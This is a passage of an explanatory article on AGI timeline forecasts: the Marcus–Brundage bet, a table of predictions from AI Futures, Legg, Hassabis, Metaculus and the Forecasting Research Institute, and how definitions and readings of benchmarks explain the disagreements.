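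The Riemann proof is the best candidate for the discovery task, but Alpöge chose the approach. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says people also set the agenda and supplied the first strategies for November's other results. One was an 83-page approach to quantum gravity that a physicist wrote with Astra, and physicists are still debating it, according to Inc. Russia.

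AI looks closest to passing the last task, which requires success on all 20 papers. Claude has already written millions of lines of checked proofs. But OpenAI's code for the Navier–Stokes problem didn't match the accompanying paper, and proving the right theorem by a different route wouldn't count as translating the given proof.

Even if AI passes the other seven tasks, Brundage can win only if it also passes at least one of the three that require top-level work with little human help, which favours Marcus. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He was probably right, but nobody can be certain without agreed tests.

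### When do forecasters expect AGI?

| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | 2027 |
| AI Futures authors | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028, reportedly now 65% |
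| Demis Hassabis | AI with the mental abilities of the human brain | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and they change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He later pushed it back. His date for fully automated programming then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported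 little further change. Three months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report. Mowshowitz, who read the same report, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 slightly below 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls his milestone "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI, which includes feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. In September he was still "comfortable" with 50% and said it was premature to declare AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia says he raised the figure to 65% after November's scientific results, but it doesn't quote him and omits the word "minimal".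 Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that his colleague Hassabis thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 expected it in two or three.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026. The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The 2050 date is the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing if that happens, so someone who held both views would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance. The institute's superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, gave 2047 on the same condition.

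### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Different definitions explain some of these gaps. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, "weakly general AI" has to pass a simple Turing test, score well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" also has to assemble a complicated model car. A forecaster who expects robots to lag behind chatbots could therefore give dates years apart for the two without contradicting herself.

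Wording can also change the answer when the definitions are almost the same. In *Futures of Intelligence*, Wesney (2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Wesney attributes the gap to the choice of definition, but a difference of 69 years suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

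Different definitions don't explain the widest gap in the table. The AI Futures forecasters define AI for white-collar work as AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, which is at least as demanding as beating a 90th-percentile professional. Yet they think it may well exist before 2028, while the institute's experts said 2050. The experts answered before METR's report, and some may since have chosen earlier dates, but one report is unlikely to remove a difference of more than 20 years.

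Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the test results mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But it adds that two people can expect the same scores and still give very different dates for human-level AI, if one of them thinks high scores are weak evidence that AI can do a whole job. It gives Lifland and the founders of Mechanize as an example.
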